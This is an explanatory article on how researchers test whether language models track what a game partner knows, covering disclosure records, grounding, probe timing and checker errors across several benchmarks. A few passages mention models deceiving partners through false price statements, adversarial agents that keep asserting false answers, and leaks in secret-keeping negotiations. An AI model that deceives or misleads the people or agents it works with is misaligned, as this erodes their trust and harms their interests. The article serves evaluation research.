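# Testing whether language models track what a partner knows in games with private information

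## What does it mean to know what a partner knows?

In a private-information game, each player holds facts the others cannot see, and play depends on what the players disclose. Bridge is one example, and a house sale or a salary negotiation has much the same structure. Since 2023, researchers have had large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, play such games in text. During or after the game, the evaluator asks the model which facts its partner, the other player, now knows. This question is called a probe if the evaluator asks it outside the game conversation, where the partner never sees it. The evaluator then checks the model's answers against a disclosure record, a list of who told which facts to whom, and when.

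### A customer and a travel agent

Suppose a customer books a trip through a travel agent by text chat. The customer starts with ten details: departure city, destination, preferred date, means of transport, class, number of travellers, seat, luggage, highest acceptable price, and a second possible date. The agent starts with one fact, that a discount is available. By the end, the customer has told the agent eight of the ten details. The customer withholds the highest price because revealing it would weaken their bargaining position, and the second date never comes up. The agent doesn't mention the discount. Both have read the rules, so the agent knows that every customer has these ten details, and the customer knows that an agent may have a discount. *clembench* (Chalamalasetti, Götze and colleagues, 2023) tested chatbots on a similar booking game.

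The table lists who holds each fact at three points in the chat.

| Fact | Start | Midway | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departure city, destination, preferred date, means of transport | Customer | Both | Both |
| Class, number of travellers, seat, luggage | Customer | Customer | Both |
| Highest price, second possible date | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Available discount | Agent | Agent | Agent |
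| Number of shared facts | 0 | 4 | 8 |

Here, a player knows a fact once they have received it in the instructions or a message. A private fact is one that a player knows and their partner does not. A shared fact is one that both players know, usually because one told the other during play.

The details are specific to this customer so that general knowledge is no help with the probe. In *Common Ground*, the psychologist Herbert Clark (2025) separates what people share as members of a community from what particular people share because they went through something together. An agent can assume that any customer knows London is in England, but it can learn that this customer wants a window seat only from the chat.

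### Both know, and both know that both know

Two people can hold the same fact without either realising that the other holds it. Philosophers call a fact mutual knowledge when everyone in a group knows it. It is common knowledge when, in addition, everyone knows that everyone knows it, everyone knows that too, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates the gap with a class in which each student has privately heard that the instructor will be late. Each may think that nobody else has heard. Once a student says it aloud, the fact becomes common knowledge, although nobody has learned anything new about the instructor. (Usage varies: in linguistics, "mutual" often refers to the stronger condition.)

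The economist Annie Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, gives the standard mathematical definitions. A player's information sorts the possible states of the world into cells, and the player can tell which cell contains the true state but cannot tell apart the states inside it. Write Π<sub>i</sub>(ω) for player i's cell when the true state is ω. Player i knows a fact A when A holds in every state of that cell:

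K<sub>i</sub>(A) = {ω : Π<sub>i</sub>(ω) ⊆ A}

If the agent can't tell whether the customer's highest price is €400 or €600, both possibilities lie in one cell for the agent. A message from the customer revealing the price would split that cell.

One of Liang's examples has six states and a fact A that holds in states 3 to 6. Player 1's cells are {1,2,3}, {4,5} and {6}, and player 2's are {1,2}, {3,4}, {5} and {6}. If the true state is 4, player 1 has narrowed it down to 4 or 5, and player 2 to 3 or 4. A holds in all of those states, so both players know A. But player 2 cannot rule out state 3, where player 1 could not rule out states 1 and 2 and so would not know A. Player 2 therefore does not know that player 1 knows A. A is common knowledge only in state 6.

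Evaluators rarely need the whole endless series. They ask first-order questions ("what does the partner know?") and second-order questions ("what does the partner think you know?"). People do not go much further themselves. In their article on chimpanzees, Premack and Woodruff (1978) put the human limit at about four embedded steps before discomfort sets in. Second-order knowledge does matter in ordinary talk, though. In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a waiter spills gravy on a guest's gown and declares that it was his fault. Both already know this, but he says it so that the guest will know that he knows. Likewise, when the travel agent writes "Lisbon on 4 May, then", the customer learns only that the agent has taken in the destination and the date.

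Such confirmations cannot produce full common knowledge if messages can get lost. Liang shows this with economist Ariel Rubinstein's email game. Two players' servers automatically confirm each email, then confirm the confirmation, and so on, and every email has a small chance of getting lost. After any finite number of emails, "I know that you know that I know" still fails at some level. In the equilibrium Liang derives, neither player ever takes an action that would benefit them only if both took it, however many confirmations have gone through.

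Clark points out that people can't feasibly check the levels one by one, because four levels already amount to 30 separate propositions for two people and 120 for three. A more plausible account, which he takes from the philosopher David Lewis, is that people rely on a shared basis, an event that shows each person both the fact and that the other has witnessed the event too. In the travel game, the chat is that basis. Both players see every message, and both know that they do, so one message can make the destination common knowledge, provided that the agent has read and understood it.

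### Grounding and keeping score

Research on common ground studies that proviso. Rubio-Fernandez and Harris (2026), in *Common ground*, define common ground as the information that participants in a conversation treat as background for their interaction. Grounding is the process by which something said becomes part of it. In the classic account, *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) argue that a contribution to a conversation has two phases. In the presentation phase, the speaker offers an utterance. In the acceptance phase, the listener gives evidence of having understood it, and the speaker registers that evidence. In their recorded example, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She is unsure of the last words and repeats them as a question. He says yes, and she answers no, which shows that she has understood him and completes his act of asking.

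Evidence of understanding varies in strength. The listener may nod or say "uh huh", may simply keep paying attention, or may go on to a fitting next turn, as the agent does by quoting second-class fares after the customer has asked for second class. The last two also prevent an endless chain of confirmations, because they add no separate acknowledgement that would itself need acknowledging. Clark and Brennan require only that both parties believe the listener has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes", which they call the grounding criterion. This criterion is stricter for a booking, which needs an exact date, than for small talk about the weather in Lisbon, where a misheard word may not matter. The idea is still used in AI evaluation. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) looks for shallow grounding, in which the parties never produce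 evidence of shared understanding that both can recognise.

Grounding explains how a single fact becomes shared. To follow many facts over a whole conversation, it helps to think of the conversation as having a score, like a baseball game, an idea from *Scorekeeping in a Language Game* (Lewis, 1979). Lewis takes the score of a baseball game at any moment to be seven numbers: the runs for each side, the inning and its half, and the strikes, balls and outs. The players' actions change the score according to rules, and the score determines what counts as correct play next. The score of a conversation includes such things as the propositions that the participants take for granted.

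Unlike baseball score, conversational score can change to fit what a participant does. A batter who walks to first base after three balls has broken the rules, and the count stays at three. But when a speaker says something that requires a missing assumption, that assumption usually becomes part of the score, as long as nobody objects. Lewis calls this accommodation. If the customer writes "my daughter would like the window seat" before giving the number of travellers, the agent will assume from then on that the customer has a daughter and that she is coming along, even though no message stated either fact.

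Lewis also asks which scoreboard is authoritative, and for baseball he considers both the lit scoreboard in the stadium and the one in the umpire's head. In tests of language models, the disclosure record is the official scoreboard, and the model's answers to probes are evidence about whatever the model has in place of a mental one. The evaluator is in the position of the audience in Clark's example from *Hamlet*, who know that Polonius is behind the wall hanging, that Gertrude knows it, and that Hamlet does not.

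*Can Visual Dialogue Models Do Scorekeeping?* (Madureira and Schlangen, 2022) tested whether models track which facts have been shared, using written dialogues about a picture that only one participant could see. Each fact about the picture counted as private until the turn in which that participant disclosed it, and as shared from then on. Madureira and Schlangen trained a classifier to recover this status, turn by turn, from the internal states of small neural networks built for such dialogues. For about 60% of the facts, the recovered status changed from private to shared at the right turn, but for some of these it also changed at other turns, as if the questioner had learned the fact and then forgotten it. Only 38% of the facts changed status at the right turn and at no other time. Madureira and Schlangen acknowledge that the classifier may be responsible for some of the errors, and that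 treating every disclosed fact as shared at once is an idealisation, since listeners misunderstand.

### Theory of mind and projection

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute knowledge, beliefs and aims to oneself and others. Premack and Woodruff, who introduced the term, called it a theory because nobody can observe these states directly and because they help predict what someone will do. *Theory of Mind* (Wellman, 2024) describes the best-known test, the false-belief task. Jill puts a toy in a drawer, someone moves it to a cupboard while she is away, and a child has to say where Jill will look.

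The travel game mostly tests something simpler than understanding false belief, because the agent does not know the highest price but is not mistaken about it. Wellman treats understanding that another person can be ignorant as a separate step, which preschoolers in North America and Europe typically reach before they understand false belief. A model could therefore do well in the travel game and still fail with a partner who has been misled.

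Projection means answering a question about the partner from one's own knowledge or preferences instead of from the evidence. A customer who projects will say the agent knows the highest price, because the customer knows it. *The Projective Way of Knowing* describes projection as a generally useful shortcut that people often apply uncritically. *The curse of knowledge in reasoning about false beliefs* (2007) reports that it can distort adults' judgements as well as children's.

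Projection is hard for evaluators to detect because it often gives the right answer. At the start of the travel chat, a customer who assumes that the agent knows everything is wrong about all ten details, but by the end the same assumption is right about eight of them. Premack and Woodruff faced a similar difficulty. They showed a chimpanzee, Sarah, films of a person struggling with a problem, such as bananas out of reach, and she picked the photograph of the solution in 21 of 24 trials. She may have worked out what the person wanted and knew, or she may have chosen what she would have done herself. They proposed varying the person in the film. If Sarah's choices stayed the same, that would support the second, simpler explanation. An evaluator can test a language model in the same way, by holding the model's own knowledge fixed, changing what the partner has heard, and checking whether the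 answer changes.

### Three abilities that can come apart

Conversation about "knowing what the partner knows" tends to run together abilities that a model may have separately.

**Knowing what the partner knows** is the first-order case. The customer should say no when asked at the end whether the agent knows the highest price. The agent should say yes when asked whether the customer knows it, even though the agent could not name the figure. Projection gives the wrong answer to both questions, because it leads the customer to credit the agent with too much knowledge and the agent to credit the customer with too little.

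**Knowing what one does not know.** If the agent has not said whether a discount is available and an evaluator asks the customer, the correct answer is "I don't know". A customer who answers "no" has wrongly taken the agent's silence to mean that there is no discount. This mistake cannot happen in Liang's mathematical model, because a player who does not know a fact always knows that he or she does not know it. A language model may not recognize that it does not know, and may give a plausible guess instead.

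Second-order knowledge means knowing what the partner thinks one knows, and the plain version of the game barely tests it. If asked which trip details the customer thinks it knows, the agent can list the eight it does know and be right. The question becomes informative when the agent's knowledge differs from what the customer thinks it knows. Suppose the customer forwards an old email without noticing that it contains the highest price. The agent now knows nine details, but the customer still thinks it knows eight. Only an agent that tracks the customer's belief separately from its own knowledge will leave the price off its list.

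Evaluators care about these abilities because cooperation, keeping secrets and deception all depend on them. A customer who wrongly assumes that the agent already has the second date won't mention it, so the agent will never look for a cheaper fare on that day. A customer who loses track of what the agent has heard may mention their highest price as though the agent already knew it. Deception also requires knowing what the agent hasn't heard, because "I can't go above €400" only works on an agent who does not know that the real limit is €600. Wellman reports that advances in children's theory of mind affect both their friendships and their lying, so an evaluator cannot tell from good answers alone how a model would use the ability.

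## How does an evaluator establish what the partner really knows?

An evaluator who runs a private-information game can list everything the two players knew beforehand, which nobody can do for an ordinary conversation, because a program deals out the facts and carries every message between the players. The disclosure record starts with the facts dealt to each player and grows with each message.

### Dealing the facts and keeping the record

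For the travel booking, the procedure runs like this:

1. The program draws a value for each of the customer's ten details, such as Lisbon from a list of cities and €600 from a range of prices. It also gives the agent a discount to offer.
2. It writes separate instructions for the two players and opens the record with ten facts that only the customer holds and one that only the agent holds.
3. The customer writes, "I'd like to take the train from Madrid to Lisbon on 4 May." A checker, which may be a simple text search or another language model, compares this message with every fact that the customer still holds alone. It finds four: departure city, destination, date and means of transport.
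4. For each of the four, the program notes who told whom, and in which message.
5. The agent asks about class and seats. The checker looks for the discount in this message and doesn't find it, so the record stays as it is.
6. The program repeats these steps until the chat ends. By then the record contains eight shared facts and three private ones.

Each entry has a message number, so the evaluator can look up the correct answer to a probe at any point in the chat. If the question is whether the agent knows the travel class, the customer should say no after the first message and yes after the message that states the class.

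The program can also make sure that the players need each other's information. In *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry*, Peng, Ma and colleagues (2025) had two models sort objects into four bins. Their program chose the final arrangement, reduced its description to a minimal set of rules, such as "these two objects belong in the same row", and split the rules between the players. Only one arrangement satisfies all the rules, but neither player's share is enough to find it.

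### Which games make disclosure easy to check?

This procedure is weakest at comparing a message with a fact. The comparison is easiest in form-filling games like the travel booking, where each detail has its own slot and a short list of possible values. The record in *clembench* covers slots of this kind.

Games in which players match two databases also have fixed fields, but a single reply can disclose a lot. *MT-PINGEVAL* (Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues, 2026) gives each player a table of people and asks the pair to find the one person who appears in both. When Bob replies that he doesn't know a Michael at Cisco, Alice learns that no row of his table lists one. A checker that looks only for names and companies from Bob's table would miss this disclosure.

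Pictures don't come with a list of facts. If a player describes a bird with a yellow head among reeds near water, someone has to decide how many facts that sentence contains, and whether "near water" is enough for the partner to know about the ripples in the background.

Free negotiation is harder still, because the private facts are usually preferences and every offer reveals something about them. A customer who turns down a €650 fare reveals something about the most they would pay without stating it. Some evaluators use the hidden preferences as the correct answers, which avoids checking messages but changes the question from what the partner knows to what the partner wants.

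### MT-PingEval

Eisenstein and colleagues chose private information that is hard to put into a short text, so that players can't simply hand all of it over. Their benchmark, MT-PingEval, has five games:

- **Chess:** each player sees one position from the same chess game, and the pair must decide which position came earlier.
- **COVR:** each player sees one photograph, and the pair must answer a question about both, such as how many of them show a woman watching a child in a helmet.
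- **MD3:** one player describes a photograph, and the other must find it among six or say that it isn't there.
- **Tangram:** this works like MD3, with four geometric shapes in place of the photographs.
- **Name-game:** this is the search for a shared acquaintance described above.

Eisenstein and colleagues also define how much exchange a game requires. Let X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub> be the two players' private information, and let player 1 give the final answer. Each player has a function, f<sub>1</sub> or f<sub>2</sub>, that turns their information and the conversation so far into a message of at most n tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). A game has the following level of interactivity if suitable functions exist that bring the expected score above a threshold c:

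- Level 0: E[score(X<sub>1</sub>, no messages)] > c
- Level 1: E[score(X<sub>1</sub>, f<sub>2</sub>(X<sub>2</sub>))] > c
- Level 2: E[score(X<sub>1</sub>, f<sub>1</sub>(X<sub>1</sub>) followed by f<sub>2</sub>(X<sub>2</sub>, f<sub>1</sub>(X<sub>1</sub>)))] > c

In a level-0 game, player 1 can answer alone. In a level-1 game, one message from player 2 is enough, and in a level-2 game player 1 can ask something first. Each further level adds a message. The travel booking is a level-1 game if messages can be long, because the customer can list every detail in one message and the agent can then book. With a limit of five words per message, the booking would take many more turns. A game that satisfies one level also satisfies all higher ones, so the designers look for games that need at least level 2. The level can't be calculated in advance, because a stronger model may convey more in a message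 or infer more from one.

To test whether models benefit from going back and forth, the researchers gave each player 128 tokens and divided them over conversations of 2, 4, 8 or 16 turns. Each player could send one message of 128 tokens in the shortest conversations and eight messages of 16 tokens in the longest. More turns should never hurt, because players can always split a long message into pieces. They should help whenever a player can use a reply to decide what to say next.

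The researchers ran 1,000 examples of each game with five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. In most cases accuracy stayed flat or fell as the number of turns rose. It fell most clearly in MD3 and Tangram, largely because the models stopped too early. In MD3, even Gemini 2.5 Pro used fewer than four of its 16 turns on average. Newer Gemini Flash models showed similar trends. Scores rose in the name-game, but so did those of a simple program that proposed one random row per turn. With 16 turns, this program beat every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning. People who played a similar version of MD3 succeeded 86–91% of the time, more often than the models, and used about 60 words per dialogue. The comparison is rough because the people spoke aloud, had no word limit and chose among more photographs.

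MT-PingEval scores only whether the players complete the task. It includes no questions about what the partner knows, and success doesn't prove that the players tracked it. In one winning name-game dialogue, Alice happened to mention the right person's name near the end, and Bob selected that row without checking the remaining details. A pair can also track each other's knowledge perfectly and still fail the chess task by miscounting the pieces.

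### When the record and the partner's knowledge differ

An evaluator who wants to ask about the partner's knowledge first has to decide what counts as a disclosure. Under a strict rule, a fact becomes shared only when a message states it, while under a lenient rule it becomes shared as soon as the partner could work it out.

Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026), in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, used both. They simulated users with 24 personal attributes, such as age and income, who chatted with a support agent over many sessions. One LLM judge, a language model that grades text, flagged an attribute when the user stated or confirmed its value. Another flagged it when the message and the earlier dialogue made some values substantially more likely than others.

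The table applies the two rules to six awkward moments in the travel chat. The customer's real limit is €600.

| What happens | Strict rule | Lenient rule | What the agent has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hint: "We're on a tight budget" | Price private | Price shared, if a rough idea counts | A rough idea |
| Inference: "I can pay €200 more than last year", and later "Last year my limit was €400" | Price private | Price shared | The price, if the agent adds the numbers |
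| Paraphrase: "the Portuguese capital" | Destination shared, unless the checker searches for "Lisbon" | Destination shared | The destination |
| False statement: "I can't go above €400" | Price private, unless the checker accepts any figure | Price private | A false belief |
| Misunderstanding: the customer writes "4/5" for 4 May, and the agent reads 5 April | Date shared | Date shared | The wrong date |
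| Guess: the agent assumes second class before the customer mentions it | Class private | Class shared | A correct guess |

After a hint, the agent can rule out most of the range for the highest price but can't name the figure. The customer should then say that the agent doesn't know the price under the strict rule, but loses a point for that answer under the lenient one. To capture more than yes or no, Kaneko and colleagues had a model label each disclosure as giving the value itself, a range or only a cue. The model's labels agreed with human ones at a Cohen's kappa of 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

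Inference is easier to handle when the facts follow fixed rules. For their sorting game, Peng and colleagues wrote an algorithm that combines known rules until no new ones emerge. For example, if A is in the same row as B, and B is in the same row as C, then A and C are in the same row. An evaluator could use the same method to mark every derivable fact as shared. However, this treats the partner as a perfect reasoner, and a real agent may never add €200 to €400. A strict rule errs the other way, because it misses what an agent learns by doing the sum.

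In open conversation, what someone "could" infer also depends on who is inferring. In Kaneko and colleagues' study, the support models correctly inferred a weighted average of about 59% of the users' attribute values from their own chats, while Gemini 3.1 Pro inferred about 66% from the same chats. If a strong model does the checking, a lenient record will therefore credit a weak partner with too much knowledge.

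The two rules should agree on a paraphrase, since the customer has plainly named the destination, but detecting paraphrases is technically difficult. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) tests whether AI agents pass on forbidden profile details by searching for normalised copies of the exact values. This search is easy to run and its results are hard to dispute, but it would miss "the Portuguese capital" for Lisbon. *ToolPrivacyBench* (2026) also searches for aliases and known variants, but does not report an overall accuracy figure for its detector because free text contains paraphrases, abbreviations and partial references. The LLM judge in *PrivacyPeek* (2026) accepts paraphrases, partial matches of identifiers and explicitly drawn inferences, which catches more but leaves more to the judge's discretion.

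A useful compromise is to let a judge recognise different wordings but require it to quote the text that supports its decision. Li, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Is Not Telling*, label information as disclosed to a user only if an exact span of the agent's visible reply supports that label. A person can then check the decision quickly.

A record that marks each fact only as private or shared cannot properly represent false statements. Suppose a customer understates the highest price they would pay. A checker that only detects whether the customer named a highest price will wrongly mark the real one as shared. A checker that compares the two prices will correctly leave the real one private, but the record will then look the same as if the customer had said nothing, even though the agent may now believe the false price. The record therefore needs a separate entry for what the partner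 has heard. *EP-Mem* (2026), a memory system for AI assistants that deal with several people, labels what each person heard as truth or cover story, and does not list anyone who heard only the cover story as knowing the truth.

Unchallenged guesses can also corrupt a record. If the agent writes "since you're flying alone" and the customer doesn't object, a careless checker may record as fact that there is one traveller. In a study by Kaneko and colleagues, the summarising model recorded values that the support agent had introduced and the user had not corrected, even though it was told to record only what the user had said. Silence is weak evidence of agreement, since the eight human participants in their pilot left 80% of the agent's assumptions and remarks about them uncorrected.

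Both rules fail when the partner ignores or misunderstands a message, because both look at what the sender wrote. Li, An and Du (2026) show in *Sanzaru* that perfect records of delivery don't solve this. In their game, three models try to defuse a simulated bomb. One can see it but cannot hear, another holds the manual but can only gesture, and the third can cut the wires but cannot see. The program logs what each player sends and what each teammate receives. Even so, a player acted on a guess about a symbol's meaning, or passed the guess on as fact, in 74% of the 771 lost games, according to language models that labelled the transcripts.

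Li and colleagues told these labelling models to count a message as understood only when the receiver's next move showed that it had understood it. This is close to the acceptance phase that Clark and Brennan describe. In the travel chat, the date would count as private until the agent offered trains for 4 May. This rule will make the record late when an agent has understood the request for a window seat but has no reason to mention it until the booking.

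Guessing is a problem for the game's design as well as for the record. If the agent can assume second class and usually be right, a strict record understates what the agent could tell an evaluator, while a lenient one counts a guess as something learned from the conversation. Peng and colleagues found that some of their trained models completed more than 81% of the sorting games without any communication, by guessing from patterns learned in training. Evaluators can test for this before relying on a game by having a model play it, or answer questions about the private facts, without seeing any messages.

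### How often do automatic checkers get it wrong?

Kaneko and colleagues compared each of their judges with human labels on 200 items, half of which the judge had flagged as disclosures. The strict judge agreed with the human labels on 92% of items and the lenient judge on 88%. These figures don't show how many errors a whole conversation would contain, because most messages disclose few facts, so a balanced sample overrepresents disclosures.

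Even a small error rate matters because errors stay in the record. If a checker handled each of the eight disclosures in the travel chat correctly 92% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all eight right in only about half the chats (0.92<sup>8</sup> ≈ 0.51). Wrongly marking a fact as shared in the second message would also make the reference answer wrong for every later probe about that fact.

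Two replications of a negotiation benchmark show that checkers can fail much more badly when the game's own software is at fault. In the benchmark, which Sahar Abdelnabi and colleagues published in 2024, six models play parties with a stake in a building project, such as a developer and an environmental group, and negotiate over five issues. Each party has secret scores for the options. A model first reasons in a private scratchpad, then uses markers to set off the part that the others may read. In the original study, GPT-4 read the conversation and judged whether a player had leaked its scores.

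Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, found that a fault in the code exposed a model's confidential text to the other players when the model left out the markers. This accounted for most of the leaks in their runs. They changed the program to tolerate small formatting errors and to end the game if it found no public answer. The leak rate then fell from 69.4% to zero for Llama-3-8B, from 44.6% to zero for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 40.8% to 0.4% for Phi-3.5-mini.

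The zeros don't rule out every leak. The new detector looks for scratchpad and plan markers in the public answers, so it would miss a player who wrote that an option was worth 30 points to it. Whether the earlier leaks were "real" depends on what the evaluator is testing. An evaluator testing whether models keep secrets has good reason to exclude them, as Pollo and colleagues did, but one testing what the partner knows has to count them, because the other players did receive the private text.

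García, Hájková and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, ran two detectors on the same benchmark. One was an LLM judge that used GPT-4o mini instead of GPT-4, and the other was a simple check for missing or misplaced markers. The table gives the share of answers each detector flagged for five of the models they tested.

| Model | Marker check | LLM judge | Flagged by both |
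|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 45.8% | 7.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.8% | 51.8% | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 43.1% | 63.1% | 39.6% |
| Phi-4 | 0.4% | 5.4% | 0% |
| Llama 3.0 70B | 0% | 4.2% | 0% |

With Qwen 2.5 7B, the judge missed most of what the marker check caught, because it didn't count an exposed plan as a leak if the plan contained no confidential scores. García and colleagues had expected it to catch all of that and more. They also found that the benchmark's parser had trouble with paraphrased offers, such as "a loan of 200 dollars" in place of "option A2".

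García and colleagues' most damaging result for the benchmark is that the lead negotiator can reach an acceptable deal without hearing from anyone else. The public instructions name the parties and describe the issues, so it can guess, for example, that the Environmental League will oppose permanent damage. Only 77 of the 720 possible deals were acceptable, yet GPT-4o mini proposed one in 90% of runs without negotiation, compared with 80% with it. With a different prompt, GPT-4o mini succeeded in 30% of runs without negotiation and 70% with it, while Qwen 2.5 32B succeeded in all of its runs either way. Some versions of this negotiation therefore come close to MT-PingEval's level 0, and the players could work out much more about each other than a record of what they said would show.

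The software fault, at least, is easy to guard against if the evaluator builds the disclosure record from the text the program actually gave each model, rather than from the message the sender was supposed to send.

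## When and how should the player be questioned?

The correct answer to a probe can change as the travel chat goes on, so even an evaluator with a complete record of what has been disclosed has to decide when to ask. The evaluator can question the customer at some points during play, as clembench does, or after every action, or once the game is over.

| Timing | What the answers show | Risk to the game | What the player needs to remember |
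|---|---|---|---|
| At a few points during play | What the player can report at those points | A question may remind the player to mention something | The chat so far |
| After every action | The turn at which an answer changes | The same risk at every turn | The chat so far, with the last message fresh |
| After the game | What the player can report once the chat is complete | None, unless the answers carry over into another game | The whole chat |

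The number of questions matters too. In a chat of ten messages with eleven facts, asking one player about every fact after every message takes 110 questions, compared with eleven for asking only once at the end.

### MindCraft: pausing a building game

Researchers questioned human players in this way before chatbots became common. In *MINDCRAFT*, Bara, CH-Wang and Chai (2021) recorded 100 games in which two people had to make a target material in the block-building game Minecraft. Each player usually had only part of the recipe, and in some games each also had tools the other lacked. They could communicate only by text chat.

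Every 75 seconds, the game paused and each player answered three questions: whether a player had already made a certain material, whether a player knew how to make it, and what a player was making at that moment. The questions came in pairs, so if one person had to say whether they knew how to make yellow wool, the other had to say whether their partner knew. Bara and colleagues treated matching answers as a measure of common ground.

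Players' answers about completed tasks matched about 80% of the time throughout the game. Their answers about what a player was currently making matched only about 12% of the time at first but over 60% by the end. Agreement about who knew which recipe steps also rose. Both players can see finished blocks, but they mostly have to learn each other's plans and knowledge through conversation.

In a pilot of 32 games, pairs with different recipes and different tools matched on only 38.5% of the knowledge questions. Pairs who both had the full recipe and all the tools still matched on only 52.9%, perhaps because neither could see that the other's recipe was complete. Each figure comes from just eight games.

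Both players can give the same wrong answer. If the travel agent has misread "4/5" as 5 April, both will still say that the agent knows the date, and their answers will count as a match. The evaluator can catch this by also asking the agent what the date is. Even so, paired questions provide the partner's own account of what they have taken in, which a disclosure record lacks.

A pause for questions can also change the game. A player who has to say whether their partner has made blue wool learns that blue wool may matter. Bara and colleagues counted chat messages in the 75 seconds before and after each question. For questions about completed tasks, pairs whose answers agreed had sent about as many messages beforehand as pairs whose answers disagreed, but the pairs who agreed sent more afterwards. Bara and colleagues think these pairs were elaborating their plan. The questions may have prompted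 some of the talk, which is hard to rule out without a group of players who never saw them.

### CollabSim: asking after every action

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CollabSim*, put the same kind of questions to language models, but after every action. They adapted four experiments from research on human teams:

- **Shape Factory:** players trade shapes to fill their orders.
- **DayTrader:** players invest money either privately or in a shared fund.
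- **Hidden Profile:** players pool scattered facts to choose the best candidate.
- **Map Task:** a guide describes a route, and a follower who cannot see it draws it.

The models were GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Qwen3.6-35B and Llama-4 Maverick. After each action, the program asked the agent three questions, each beginning "At this moment". In Shape Factory and DayTrader, the questions covered how the agent assessed the situation, what it thought the other participants were trying to do, and what it planned to do. In the other two games, the first question was instead what the agent thought it and its partners were trying to do.

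Chen and colleagues looked at how confident the agents said they were, and used a program that compares the meanings of sentences to measure how similar different agents' answers were. They did not check the answers against a record.

Confidence generally rose as a game went on, but it predicted success poorly. In the basic version of Map Task, Llama-4 agents with ordinary persona prompts reported an average confidence of 0.95 and drew routes with an accuracy of 0.05. GPT-5.5 agents reported an average confidence of 0.93 and had an accuracy of 0.52.

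Average similarity ranged from 0.797 in Map Task to 0.894 in DayTrader, where players have only two ways to invest. In three of the four games, agents' answers differed most on the question about their partners' intentions. In Hidden Profile, for example, similarity was 0.912 for the first question and 0.856 for the one about partners. Chen and colleagues conclude that agents find it hardest to align on what their partners intend.

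The measure may explain part of this gap. If an evaluator asked both players in the travel chat what their partner was trying to do, the customer might answer "sell me a ticket" and the agent "get to Lisbon cheaply". Both answers would be right but have little in common. Two players who made the same mistake would score well.

CollabSim asks about intentions, so its questions don't test whether an agent knows which facts its partner has. But an evaluator could keep the schedule and change the questions. Asking the customer after every message whether the agent knows the class would show after which message the customer first answers yes.

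### What a question after the game misses

Questioning the model only after the game doesn't show when it noticed a disclosure, or whether it noticed during play at all. A language model usually receives the whole chat again along with the question, so it can look for the answer there. Suppose two models play the customer in separate games, and each states the class in the fifth message. One treats the class as shared from then on, while the other loses track and states it twice more. After the game, both correctly say that the agent knows the class, but the second may have worked this out only when the evaluator asked.

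In *Believed but Not Said* (2026), Huang, Zou and colleagues had groups of ten agents discuss a factual question for 16 rounds. In some groups, one or three of the agents were adversaries who kept asserting the same false answer. After each round, the program privately asked the question of every agent that was not an adversary. With three adversaries, five of the six models reached half their final rate of false answers within one round. GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest rate after the first round, 23%, but the highest at the end, 76%. Final answers alone would not have revealed its early resistance.

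Questioning agents after every round still leaves some doubt about timing. An agent that speaks third may change its answer after the ninth agent speaks, so the answer it gives after the round may not be the one it held when it spoke. Huang and colleagues checked this by comparing the first speaker's message with its answer from just before the round, and the last speaker's message with its answer from just after, so that no other message came between the two. Their main finding still held. With three adversaries, agents gave the false answer privately in 51.6% of turns but endorsed it in the chat in only 19.7%, so an evaluator could not have learned their private answers by reading the chat.

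Late questions also leave few private facts to ask about. An evaluator who wants 100 questions with the correct answer "no" needs 17 travel chats at the midpoint, when the agent lacks six of the customer's details, but 50 at the end, when it lacks only two. The two remaining facts are not typical, either. Customers have an obvious reason to hide their highest price, so a model could guess that the agent doesn't know it without having read the chat. (A later section deals with how to score yes-or-no answers when most of the correct ones are "yes".)

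Finally, a post-game question is partly a test of memory. Huang and colleagues' agents saw only the last five rounds of discussion, both when they spoke and when they answered questions. A travel agent with that limit could be told the destination in the first round and no longer be able to see it by the end. In *Lyfe Agents*, Kaiya, Naim and colleagues (2023) studied agents that store summaries of their experiences and later retrieve a few of them. In a simulated murder mystery, one agent had seen the killer flee with a bloody knife. When the researchers interviewed the agents after the simulation, they found that an agent might never hear this testimony, might not store it, or might not retrieve it when asked. A wrong answer to a post-game probe could have any of these causes, and only the first would mean that the information had never reached the agent.

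Many post-game questionnaires don't cover the partner's knowledge. In *Simulating Teams with LLM Agents* (2025), agents finish a team mission, then state their role, describe their team and say whether the mission succeeded. Next, they rate the team's work from 1 to 10, for example on how well everyone ensured that the goals were clear. For some questions, they estimate how a teammate in another role would rate the same thing, or would rate the agent itself. This requires taking another's perspective, but there is no disclosure record to check the ratings against. For their sorting game, Peng and colleagues instead question the human player, who rates whether the bot's information was useful, whether the bot made good use of the human's information, and whether its behaviour was confusing. A bot can get good ratings without being able to say what the human knew.

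### Keeping the questions out of the game

An evaluator can question a language model during play without the interruption that human players face. The program copies all the text the model has received so far, adds the question, and sends the copy as a separate request. Play then continues from the original text, which contains neither the question nor the answer.

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), language models play a game in which a group must contribute money to avert a shared loss. The program asks one player ten questions in each of rounds 1, 5 and 10. Each question is a separate request that repeats the round's instructions for making a decision, with only the last instruction replaced by the question. Eight of the ten questions concern the rules, and the models answered all 3,600 of these correctly. On a question about which choice would pay more, Qwen3-235B was right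 only 33% of the time and Grok 4.20 only 46%. Both had answered the rule questions correctly, so they are unlikely to have failed because they didn't know the rules. An evaluator of the travel game could include similar controls, such as asking the customer to state their own highest price before asking whether the agent knows it.

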